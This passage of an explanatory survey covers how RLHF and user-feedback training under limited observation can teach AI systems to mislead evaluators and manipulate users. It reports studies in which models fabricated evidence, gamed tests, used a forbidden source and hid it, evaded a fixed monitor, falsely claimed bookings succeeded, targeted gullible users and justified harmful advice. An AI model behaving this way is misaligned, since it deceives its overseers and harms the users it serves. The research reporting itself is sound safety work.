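The problem arises because the evaluator's belief stays the same while training changes the policy. An evaluator who knew that the assistant now suppresses every error would read silence in the logs as failure. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows the policy and reasons perfectly about what it would do, but they call this unrealistic. An evaluator who knew the policy that well could judge it without looking at any logs.

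Changing the evaluator's answers doesn't always help either. Suppose an assistant has a mediocre option and a good one whose results look identical, except that the good one occasionally fails visibly. RLHF has to give the identical-looking results the same score whatever the evaluator answers, so the good option can't win. If that score is higher than the failure's, RLHF selects the mediocre option because it never fails visibly. If it is lower, RLHF selects the failure.

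### Building the belief into the model

If the system knows what the evaluator believes on seeing each observation, it can fit the comparisons with G_obs and solve for G. This works completely in the NumPy example. The system can learn how much stopping after Python is worth from logs that the evaluator can't misread. If the evaluator rates a silent log 0.5 units above that, and thinks there is a 10% chance that silence means success, then a quiet success must be worth 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 units.

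In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the evaluator's comparisons still reveal only the average value of the two cases. If the evaluator thinks both equally likely, the system could add 100 units to the value of success with suppression and subtract 100 from success without it, and every comparison would stay the same. A system that adopted these values would always suppress errors.

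In general, the true return could differ from the inferred one by any function G′ that satisfies

Σ B(s′ | o) × G′(s′) = 0 for every observation o

provided that some reward function could produce it. Comparisons determine the return, up to a constant, only if zero is the only such function. Unlike potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, this ambiguity can change what the system should do. Lang and colleagues even construct a case in which some of the returns that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF.

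They compared the two approaches in four simulated settings, two for each example. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the method that used the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, a CUDA setting, the policy it learned still suppressed errors because of the ambiguity. The other CUDA setting had the same ambiguity, and they attributed the method's success there to luck.

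The belief model does not have to be perfect. If no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred return, though the constant of proportionality affects how much error is tolerable. In the NumPy example, a system that assumed 11% instead of 10% would infer that a quiet success is worth 4.5 units and would still correctly prefer it to a verbose success, worth 4. At 15%, it would infer 3.3 units and wrongly choose the verbose log.

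### Beliefs about features instead of whole histories

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security hole, because real evaluators don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of commands on a computer. The true return is the sum of each feature's strength times its reward, and the evaluator's rating is the same sum calculated with the strengths they believe are present.

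One of their examples is code review. Suppose valid code is worth 2 units to the evaluator and a security hole −5. The evaluator overlooks the hole in a valid program and rates it 2. Ordinary RLHF would learn that programs like this one are good. A system that accounts for the oversight attributes the 2 units to validity alone. But if the evaluator never notices any security hole, the ratings are compatible with any value for security holes, even a positive one. A single program that the evaluator rates −3 after noticing its hole is enough to show that a hole is worth −5. The system can then score the first program −3 as well, even though the evaluator rated it 2. So the evaluator doesn't have to catch every problem, but it helps greatly if they catch each kind at least sometimes.

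Prior knowledge can supply some of the missing information. In another example, a robot hand presses a button in a small grid that the evaluator sees only from below. The ratings leave the return ambiguous if the system allows mirror-image situations to have different rewards, but not if it assumes that the evaluator doesn't care which way round the scene is.

Lang and Forré also show that the belief model need not be exact. An assumed model "covers" the true one if, whatever the evaluator wants, it can reproduce both the true returns and the evaluator's ratings. They prove that if a covering model leaves no ambiguity about the return, it leads to the correct one, even if its features differ from those the evaluator uses.

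For practical use, they propose taking the features from the internal activations of a large language model, because many human concepts correspond to simple combinations of these activations. One version of the model would read the full record, and another would imitate the evaluator's limited understanding. The system would learn from the ratings how much weight to give each feature of the second version, then apply the same weights to the features of the first. The hard part is making the second version miss what the evaluator misses. They suggest showing it only what the evaluator saw, asking it to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable stage of its training. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and they did not test it. Their theorem also requires the assumed model to cover the true one exactly, and they have no result for models that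 nearly do.

### When real people did the checking

All the evaluators so far were simulated. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training leads models to mislead real people. They used two small, now dated language models of about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

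The question-answering model was trained in two ways, each with a different reward model. One was trained to imitate people's judgements of such arguments, and the other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, the reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

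Next, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The readers could consult the passage, and the students could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. Each task had 250 questions.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
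|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, imitated judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The outputs became barely more correct, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. After the first kind of training, evaluators choosing between two answers did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF, so they were not making less effort.

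The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often when defending a wrong answer. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the evaluators' own tests. In one case, its program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full test suite. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full suite but failed the evaluator's first test.

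Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. These models gave more correct outputs and misled people far less often when wrong, so the problem was the original reward, not reinforcement learning. The programming result fits the theory of partial observability well, because the reward covered only what evaluators typically check. The result in the first row of the table fits less well. The people whose judgements trained that reward model had no time limit, so errors in the reward model may explain part of the effect.

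The misleading outputs were also hard to detect from the models' internal activations. A detector that uses these activations had scored 99.3% (guessing would score 50%) on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the models in this study.

### Hidden products, hidden outcomes and hidden actions

Sometimes nobody can see what matters because it hasn't happened yet. A shopper can rate a chatbot's advice about televisions straight away, but learns only later whether the one they bought is any good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of shopping in *RLHS*. Only the chatbot could see every product's features. A larger language model played the customers, who chose a product and rated the service.

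As RLHF went on, customers' satisfaction rose steadily while their average true utility fell below zero, the score for buying nothing. In one case, the chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K screen that two of the televisions had one, though none did.

Liang and colleagues then simulated the outcome of the purchase before asking for the rating. Satisfaction and true utility now rose together. The simulation may contain mistakes, but the chatbot can't exploit them by making false claims, because the outcome doesn't depend on what it said about the product. In a study with real participants, this training also led to better outcomes and higher satisfaction than ordinary RLHF. The method needs a reasonable simulation, but it doesn't need a model of the evaluator's beliefs, because the evaluator sees the simulated outcome instead of guessing it.

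*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examines what chatbots say when they mislead. In its marketplace test, RLHF raised the share of answers with the top rating by 48%, to more than 80%. It also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements. Checking only for false statements would therefore miss some misleading answers.

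Evaluators can miss even more when AI agents search the web or make purchases. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained three small models to answer questions by searching, and gave them access to a source of correct answers that the models were forbidden to use. The reward depended only on the final answer. All three models used the forbidden source for less than 1% of questions before training and more than 99% afterwards. After training, they also presented the forbidden answer as an ordinary search result for 5% to 15% of questions, depending on the model.

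The effect was less consistent in role-play, where a user questioned agents about their mistakes or hidden motives. The rate of deception rose from 88% to 93% in one model but fell from 69% to 31% in another. Training on outcomes alone can therefore make deception nearly universal where it is rewarded, but doesn't always increase it.

Li and colleagues object that the belief models described above need someone to list the possible beliefs by hand, which is impractical for open-ended tasks. They instead have a second language model, the monitor, read the agent's full record and quote evidence of deception. A third model checks whether the quoted evidence supports the accusation, and if it does, the agent loses reward. In theory, the agent does worse by deceiving if this check is accurate enough and the penalty exceeds the gain from fooling the evaluator.

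The monitor has to keep learning alongside the agent. With a fixed monitor that only gave verdicts, use of the forbidden source fell at first, then rose as the agents found wordings the monitor didn't detect. Use of the source ended at 100%, 99.7% and 37% in the three models. With a monitor that kept training, it ended at 0% in all three, and the agents answered 38–47% of questions correctly without cheating. A monitor with 3 billion parameters worked just as well on an agent with 8 billion. Training agents to monitor their own reasoning also stopped the cheating, but they then answered at most 27% of questions correctly.

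In these tests, using the forbidden source left a clear trace in the record. If an agent's actions have unrecorded effects, the monitor has to guess at them, as the evaluator does.

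## People who are still learning, and people whose preferences can be changed

Someone who has just moved to a town may try a different café every day for a month to find out which one they like. Their tastes stay the same, but a fixed model that ignores learning would make them look indifferent between the cafés. A recommender system raises a harder problem because it can change what its users like, and it may score better by doing so than by recommending what they already like.

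### Watching someone learn

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies an observer who watches a person who is still learning make T choices. After each choice, the learner finds out how rewarding it was, but the observer sees only the choice. The observer must estimate the learner's reward function at every step, and what the observer can infer about it depends on how the learner improves.

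One possibility is that the learner's average regret vanishes over time. Let R\* be the true reward and aₜ the choice at step t. The learner is "no-regret" if

maxₐ Σ R\*(a) − Σ R\*(aₜ) ≤ f(T)

for some f(T) that grows more slowly than T. If f(T) is √T, for example, the learner loses at most 10 units over 100 choices and at most 100 over 10,000, so the average loss per choice falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

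The helper can then find the best option simply by assuming that it is the learner's latest choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a helper who acts on this assumption at every step loses at most 1 + f(T) in total, because the helper repeats the learner's choices one step late. For a learner who moves between states, the helper copies their last choice in each state, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives a bound of |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states.

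The observer can't learn how strong the preferences are. Suppose a newcomer goes to the same café every day from the start. They may love it and hate all the others, or they may like every café equally. Either way, their regret is zero and the record of their visits is the same. Any values the observer guesses will be wrong by a constant amount in at least one of these cases, so the total error grows in proportion to T.

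The learner's mistakes are again informative. Suppose the learner chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using their current estimate of each option's value, and these estimates approach the true values. Specifically, the largest error at each step, summed over T steps, is at most f(T), which again grows more slowly than T. The observer counts how often the learner has chosen each option and finds the values that would lead a Boltzmann-rational person to choose with those frequencies.

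For example, suppose the scenic path is worth 1 unit more to a walker than the street, and β is 1. For the first 20 walks, the walker thinks the routes are equally good and picks at random. After that, they know the true values and take the scenic path 73% of the time. If the frequencies match these probabilities, the estimated difference is 0.78 units after 100 walks and 0.98 after 1,000, because the early walks distort the estimate less as the record grows.

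In general, with probability at least 1 − ε, the observer's largest error at step t is at most

(1/κ) × [ (2/β) × √( 2 ln(2|A|(T − 1)/ε) / (t − 1) ) + f(t − 1)/(t − 1) ]

where |A| is the number of options. The square root covers bad luck in a limited record, and the last term covers the learner's own early mistakes. κ is the lowest probability of any option, either in the record so far or under the learner's true values. An option that the learner rarely picks therefore makes the bound much looser, and the bound applies only once they have tried everything. If f(t) is √t, the errors added up over T steps grow roughly like √(T log T), so the average error goes to zero. A similar bound holds for learners who move between states, with more weight on the states they visit often.

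The paper leaves two conjectures open. Both are that some algorithm can limit the total KL divergence between the choices implied by the estimated values and those implied by the true values. The conjectured limit is of order β√(|A|T) for a single repeated choice, and β√T times a polynomial in the numbers of states and options in other cases. Either result would also limit the loss from acting on the estimated best option. For a repeated choice, the bound on values already gives a weaker guarantee. If no estimated value is off by more than e, the option that looks best is at most 2e worse than the true best option.

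All of this requires the observer to know β, and requires R\* to stay the same while the person learns. A Boltzmann learner must also eventually estimate every value perfectly, which *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* acknowledges is not a realistic model of people with limited abilities.

### When the system changes the person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that last requirement. In their dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), the person has a cognitive state θ, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate events, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The system's action a changes both the world and the person, with probabilities

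T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each reward function can also score events that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. For instance, a sober person can have firm views about whether friends should give them the car keys once they are drunk.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first, scoring each exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. An exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further exposures at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops, he returns to his original state. Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's scores, each given by Bob as he is at that step.

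| Number of steps | Total if the system leaves Bob alone | Total if it always shows him conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three steps on, the system scores higher by converting Bob, though by his original standards ten steps of conspiracy theories are worth −1,000. The system learns to predict Bob's reactions as part of its environment. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over a long period have roughly this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

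An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best under it makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would if the system did nothing. Carroll and colleagues prove that such incentives are common when a system adds up the scores from each step. Their theorem covers people with two possible reward functions and a one-way switch between them. If the average score per step after the switch can exceed the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the switch.

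Carroll and colleagues give a second example with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she is energised, she scores it at 100 and is glad the trainer kept going. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender not to convert Bob, but no formula that uses only the numbers can tell the two cases apart.

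Treating θ as part of the state of the world, with a single reward function, does not avoid the problem, because the designer still has to decide how that function scores an exposure that Bob hates beforehand and welcomes afterwards. If the function uses Bob's view at each step, it is the objective in the table above. Otherwise, the designer has to choose some other view for it to use.

### Why the original preferences are not a safe choice

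Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him if the system met him before he had seen any conspiracy theories. If it met him afterwards, the best policy would be to keep him converted. If he lost interest, the system would win him back, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Fitting a new reward function periodically may not help, because a converted Bob would again ask for more conspiracy theories.

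A similar thing can happen without a dramatic conversion. Suppose a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. If developers then train it to satisfy those early preferences over long conversations, it may keep encouraging those thoughts, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

Maximising people's initial preferences does not remove the incentive to change people either. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it and score every later time step at −10. A system that maximises his initial preferences will still motivate him to become a poet and keep him one. Carroll and colleagues show that in cases like this the person's later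 scores can be arbitrarily low.

### Shorter planning horizons

Some researchers have proposed keeping systems myopic, so that they plan only a step or so ahead. This would protect Bob, since converting him brings no net gain within two steps. A short horizon also rules out influence that takes many steps.

However, a system with a short planning horizon can miss the losses from influence as well as the gains. Suppose an ordinary video is worth 2 units of engagement and a clickbait video 3, but after one clickbait video the user loses trust, and everything the system shows is worth only 1. A system that looks one step ahead picks the clickbait. Over ten steps, showing clickbait from the start yields 3 + 9 × 1 = 12 units, while showing only ordinary videos yields 20. A system that plans ten steps ahead, and replans after every step, always puts off the clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues,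 avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

So the best horizon depends on the kind of influence. A longer horizon may stop a system from producing clickbait but also make it worthwhile for the system to convert Bob. A designer can't expect to know in advance every kind of influence a system might discover.

### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. The table applies each to Bob over ten steps, starting before his first exposure.

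| Objective | Preferences used for scoring | Result for Bob | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each step | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with, applied to every step | Converts him | Ignores all earlier objections, so converting him pays even within one step |
| Initial reward | Those the person started with | Leaves him alone | Can lock people in, or make them miserable for the sake of an old ambition |
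| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each step, but the system may not change how they develop | Leaves him alone | Rules out good influence too, and often permits little beyond inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those at the present step, with no planning ahead | Leaves him alone | Picks clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
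| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Someone has to choose, and the system may still push people away from the chosen preferences |
| ParetoUD | All the sets the person could come to have | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

There is a case for final reward, because people are often better judges of an experience in hindsight. RLHF for language models resembles this approach, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds.

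ParetoUD takes a different approach from the others. The letters UD stand for "unambiguous desirability". A policy π has this property if every version of the person that the system could bring about would rate it at least as highly as a system that does nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ

where EU_θ is the expected total score according to R_θ. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other passing policy improves on for some version of the person without making it worse for another. It may still influence people, but only in ways to which no version of them objects.

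For Bob, this rule allows only inaction. Over ten steps, his original self scores inaction at 100. Each exposure replaces a score of 10 with one of −100, so a policy with k exposures scores 100 − 110k, which is below 100 unless k = 0. His converted self scores inaction at −1,000 and would prefer almost anything else, but inaction still passes because it is the rule's baseline. By the same arithmetic, the rule forbids the trainer from ever nudging Diana. The rule is more useful when a person's possible selves disagree less, as they might about learning to read. Carroll and colleagues add that if a system can do nothing that is unambiguously good, its developers should perhaps ask whether to build it at all.

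These toy examples show only that each objective can fail, not how often it would. They also assume that the designer knows every reward function a person could have and how the system's actions would change one into another. Real systems would have to learn this from data, and it is often hard to define what "doing nothing" means for a system. But since the objectives fail even with full knowledge, better inference alone would not fix them.

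### Simulated recommender systems

In an earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues examined how much a recommender might shift its users' preferences, and whether a developer could predict the shift before releasing the system. They tested this on simulated users.

Each user's preferences were a direction on a circle, and users valued items more if they pointed the same way. Users chose among items by the Boltzmann formula. Their preferences then changed according to a model from economics, in which people drift towards preferences they expect to be easy to satisfy. Users chose more predictably when their preferences were in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving their preferences there.

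The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement over the long term and another to maximise it only at the next step. They then retrained both with an objective that gave equal weight to three scores:

- engagement according to the user's current preferences
- the value of the same items according to the user's initial preferences
- their value according to the preferences the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random

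Random recommendations served as a rough substitute for having no recommender at all. The table shows the average totals for 1,000 simulated users.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next step only, retrained | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, retrained | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

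The ordinary long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one. It did so by driving users into one region of the circle, where they chose items that were worth nothing by their original standards. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction but not as far, which agrees with the theory that short-sightedness reduces influence without removing it.

Retraining the long-term recommender kept users much closer to both reference points. Carroll and colleagues call the drop in engagement slight, but it was about 30%, which a company that sells advertising would probably not consider slight. The higher scores in the other columns don't prove that users were better off, because the new objective rewarded those scores directly.

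For the more practical result, the researchers trained a neural network on 7,500 records of which items simulated users had seen and chosen. It learned to estimate preferences almost as accurately as a calculation given the exact rules for how preferences change. When they retrained the long-term recommender on the network instead of the users, the three scores totalled 15.52, compared with 16.05 with the users. The network overestimated the total for the recommender that maximised engagement alone, predicting 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33, but it still ranked the recommenders correctly.

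A developer could in principle do the same with real logs before exposing anyone to a new system. However, the method needs a model of how people choose given their preferences. The network performed well with one wrong model, but real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways than those of the simulated users. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation to reveal the incentive to shift preferences. The simulation is therefore evidence that the mechanism works and that a developer could detect it, but not that existing recommenders behave this way.

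Users can also try to steer the system themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models people who decide rationally whether to start watching something but impulsively how long to continue. Suppose tempting videos hold someone for ten minutes on average and useful ones for five. A recommender that maximises viewing time will keep offering tempting videos unless the user turns them down more than half the time. Refusing means giving up some enjoyment now for a benefit that comes only later.

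Shirali proves that users who look further ahead than a critical horizon can align the algorithm with their interests, while the algorithm effectively aligns everyone else with its objective. This horizon can be long, but a signal that takes a little extra effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, shortens it considerably. The result is theoretical and assumes that users' interests stay the same throughout a session. It would not help a converted Bob, who no longer wants to steer the algorithm elsewhere.

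### Which preferences should count?

Some changes in preference are fairly easy to handle. If Derek wants to be a poet only because he has a false idea of a poet's life, the assistant can aim for what he would want if he knew more. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) regard such informed preferences as a partial solution in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. This approach works when people change their minds because they learn something or think harder. But people also drift, adapt to bad circumstances, or deliberately take up a new way of life, and their later preferences need not be better informed than their earlier ones. In Parfit's case, Derek already accepts that poetry may not make him happy.

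One response is to treat a person's past, present and future selves as different people and add up their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that nobody knows how to weight the selves, and that the approach ignores what makes them one person. If each self is weighted by how long it lasts, a system can also increase the weight of the self it favours by making that self last longer, as the recommender does to Bob.

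#### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that systems will influence people and propose to limit how much. They compare the person's expected preferences under the system with those under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at step t, the system must satisfy

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

where B is a total budget for influence. Suppose a user would naturally want 50% of their reading to be long articles, and a recommender lowers this to 48%, then 46%, then 44%. The distances are 2, 4 and 6 points, which add up to 12. With B at 20 and δ_max at 5, the recommender breaks the rule at the third step.

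Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit how fast preferences change, but as written it limits how far they are from the baseline at any time. A lasting change also uses up some of the budget at every step, so even a welcome shift of 2 points would exhaust a budget of 20 after ten steps. Because the rule compares averages, a system equally likely to push someone far to the political left or far to the right could pass with a distance of zero. The DR-MDP definition would count this as influence, since it compares the whole range of possible outcomes.

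Along with the limit, Kanwal and Tran require, among other things, that the person endorse the whole course of events when looking back on it, and that the system not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate. A converted Bob would probably endorse his conversion, so the first requirement would not protect him, but the second might. The proposal is an untested sketch that doesn't specify the size of the budgets or how to measure distances between preferences.

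Choosing a baseline again requires a judgement about what is good for people. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing a teaching system with a human tutor instead of with no intervention. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for someone whose life is already on a harmful course, for example because of addiction. A strict limit on influence would then prevent the system from helping.

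#### Norms instead of preferences

Others think that preferences are the wrong target. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most of them never define values and rely on preferences as a stand-in. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against treating preferences as the starting point, because people form them from their values and reasons, often on the spot. A single score for each option may be good enough for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people willingly trade cost against quality or time against comfort, but not for an assistant that helps someone for years in many parts of life.

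Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that raters in RLHF rarely report their own preferences. They judge how well a response follows instructions or how harmful it is, so they are applying a standard for a particular kind of work. The researchers think developers should make this explicit and train each system to meet standards suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. For a general assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant, one that stays uncertain about what the person wants, doesn't pretend to know the answer to hard choices, lets the person's values change without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others on the person's behalf.

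Under this view, a standard for assistants could permit a trainer to nudge someone who has asked for help with exercise but forbid a recommender to win people over with falsehoods, a distinction the numbers did not capture. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that models of preferences record the result of people's reasoning but not the reasoning itself, and so have trouble telling genuine progress from arbitrary change. The assistant would still need a model of the human to infer what each user wants, but satisfying those wants would no longer be its whole task.

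A norm written into the instructions does not by itself remove the incentive to influence people. A system that is scored on how well it carries out each instruction, and tries to maximise its total score, has a reason to persuade users to give it easier instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building systems that have preferences about how to carry out a given series of instructions but do not prefer one series to another. Such a system would gain nothing by steering the user, but they say it remains unclear how to engineer this at scale.

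Norms also go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that current training methods fix their target when developers collect the data, while users and the world keep changing. Replacing raters' preferences with their standards would not solve this problem unless someone kept revising the standards.

A more fundamental objection is that a society's norms can be bad. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) warns that they may encode exclusion or domination, and that describing what people accept is different from endorsing it. Negotiation doesn't necessarily solve this. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, also rejects preferences as a target but doubts the proposed remedy. If the parties hold harmful values, negotiation may approve them.

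*Position* therefore proposes a floor of requirements that no agreement can override, and accepts that this would exclude a great many preferences that people really have. Someone has to decide what goes into the floor, just as someone has to choose the privileged reward in the table of objectives, but the floor requires less agreement. The people who set it have to agree on what systems must never do to people like Bob, but not on what Derek should do with his life.

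## Manipulation learned from user feedback

Companies that run chatbots can train them on feedback from users as well as from paid raters. A thumbs up costs the company nothing and comes from the people the product is meant to serve. To train on it, a developer has to assume something about why users press the button, and the simplest assumption is that a thumbs up means the reply helped them.

People also approve of replies that flatter them or hide bad news. Suppose a chatbot talks to people who are trying to quit smoking. An honest reply gets a thumbs up 50% of the time, and a reply that encourages them to have a cigarette gets one 70% of the time. At first, 1% of replies encourage smoking. If the developer repeatedly trains the model to imitate the replies that got a thumbs up, each round multiplies the odds of a reply that encourages smoking by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. Such replies make up 53%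 of the total after 14 rounds and 89% after 20. This can happen without the developer asking for such replies or the model planning to mislead anyone.

### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran this kind of training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Another language model wrote about 128,000 starting prompts in 28 sub-environments, such as gambling or flight booking. Training repeated these steps:

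1. The current model talks to a sample of simulated users.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. KTO, the method for learning from single good or bad marks, adjusts the model.

The researchers stopped training when the ratings levelled off. They then examined the version with the highest ratings, the one a developer would probably release.

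| Use | Starting prompts | Simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800 on 12 topics | Has a harmful urge and likes replies that support it | To encourage the urge and leave out the consequences |
| Booking help | 12,800 for 4 kinds of booking | Cannot see that the booking has failed | To say it succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on actions | 25,600 on 8 topics | Is unsure about doing something risky, and enjoys it if they do | To play down the risks so that more users go ahead |
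| Political questions | 12,800 for 4 political leanings | Reveals an opinion through the question | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her on how to avoid notice.

Before training, the model behaved well in almost all of these situations, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. KTO finds new behaviour only through random variation in the model's replies, so training must have responded to small differences in the ratings, as in the smoking example. A simpler method that only imitated the best conversations gave similar results more slowly.

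The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so short planning horizons don't prevent this problem, though they can remove some of the influence incentives described in the previous section. Williams and colleagues call it feedback gaming because the model mostly exploits flaws in how people already judge replies, without necessarily changing what they want.

### Harming only the users who reward it

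In these first experiments, every user was gameable, meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear a hard truth. Williams and colleagues therefore added users who rated good advice more highly. Each user had a short profile, like the notes a chatbot might keep from earlier conversations. Gameable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, while the other profiles suggested independence.

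Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the model learned to recognise them. It encouraged their harmful urges and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

A simple example shows why training favours this. Suppose ordinary users rate honest advice 8 and encouragement 2, while gameable users rate honest advice 4 and encouragement 10.

| Policy | Average rating with 2% gameable users |
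|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone | 2.16 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 8.04 |

Targeting raises the average by only 0.12 points, so a developer watching this figure would see a slight improvement and no reason for concern. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of missing the problem.

The model could also learn whom to target from a trait unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, with gameable users preferring red and the others blue. The model learned to target the red group even faster than it had the gullible one. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

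In another follow-up, gameable and non-gameable users started with identical messages and no profile, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of the rest. A model that targets users based on weak cues can therefore harm people who never rewarded the behaviour.

### Safeguards and tests that missed the harm

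One possible safeguard is to keep training the model on examples of safe behaviour. Williams and colleagues mixed in two public datasets of judgements about helpful and harmless answers. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour fell only slightly.

A second model, GPT-4o-mini, was also used to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. The versions tested used a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point scale of harm, and the rejected conversations were also tried as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the trained model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to steer users away from booking, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This also avoids admitting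 the error, and it is harder to recognise as manipulation.

In therapy talk and political questions, the filter caught much of the blatant harm, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that got through. A stricter filter might catch more of these, though it would also discard more acceptable conversations.

Williams and colleagues tested the models on public benchmarks for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them, but these did little to reveal the harmful behaviour. Models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training, and when 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the difference in scores disappeared. Adding safety data improved the trained models' benchmark scores, but the models still encouraged harmful urges in therapy conversations. The benchmarks most likely missed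 this behaviour because they lacked the cues that triggered it.

When a language model read conversations of the kind used in training, it could spot the more obvious harm but was less reliable at detecting subtle steering. Outside evaluators also usually have no access to such conversations.

The researchers then asked a trained therapy model to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, although training had never involved written reasoning. A monitor who believed these justifications could be misled. They don't establish that the model intended to manipulate anyone, because written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply.

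The same training also made three Gemma-2 models from Google much more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters, so the result was not limited to Llama. All of these models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so the experiments don't show how strongly the training would affect the latest models.

### What simulated users can show

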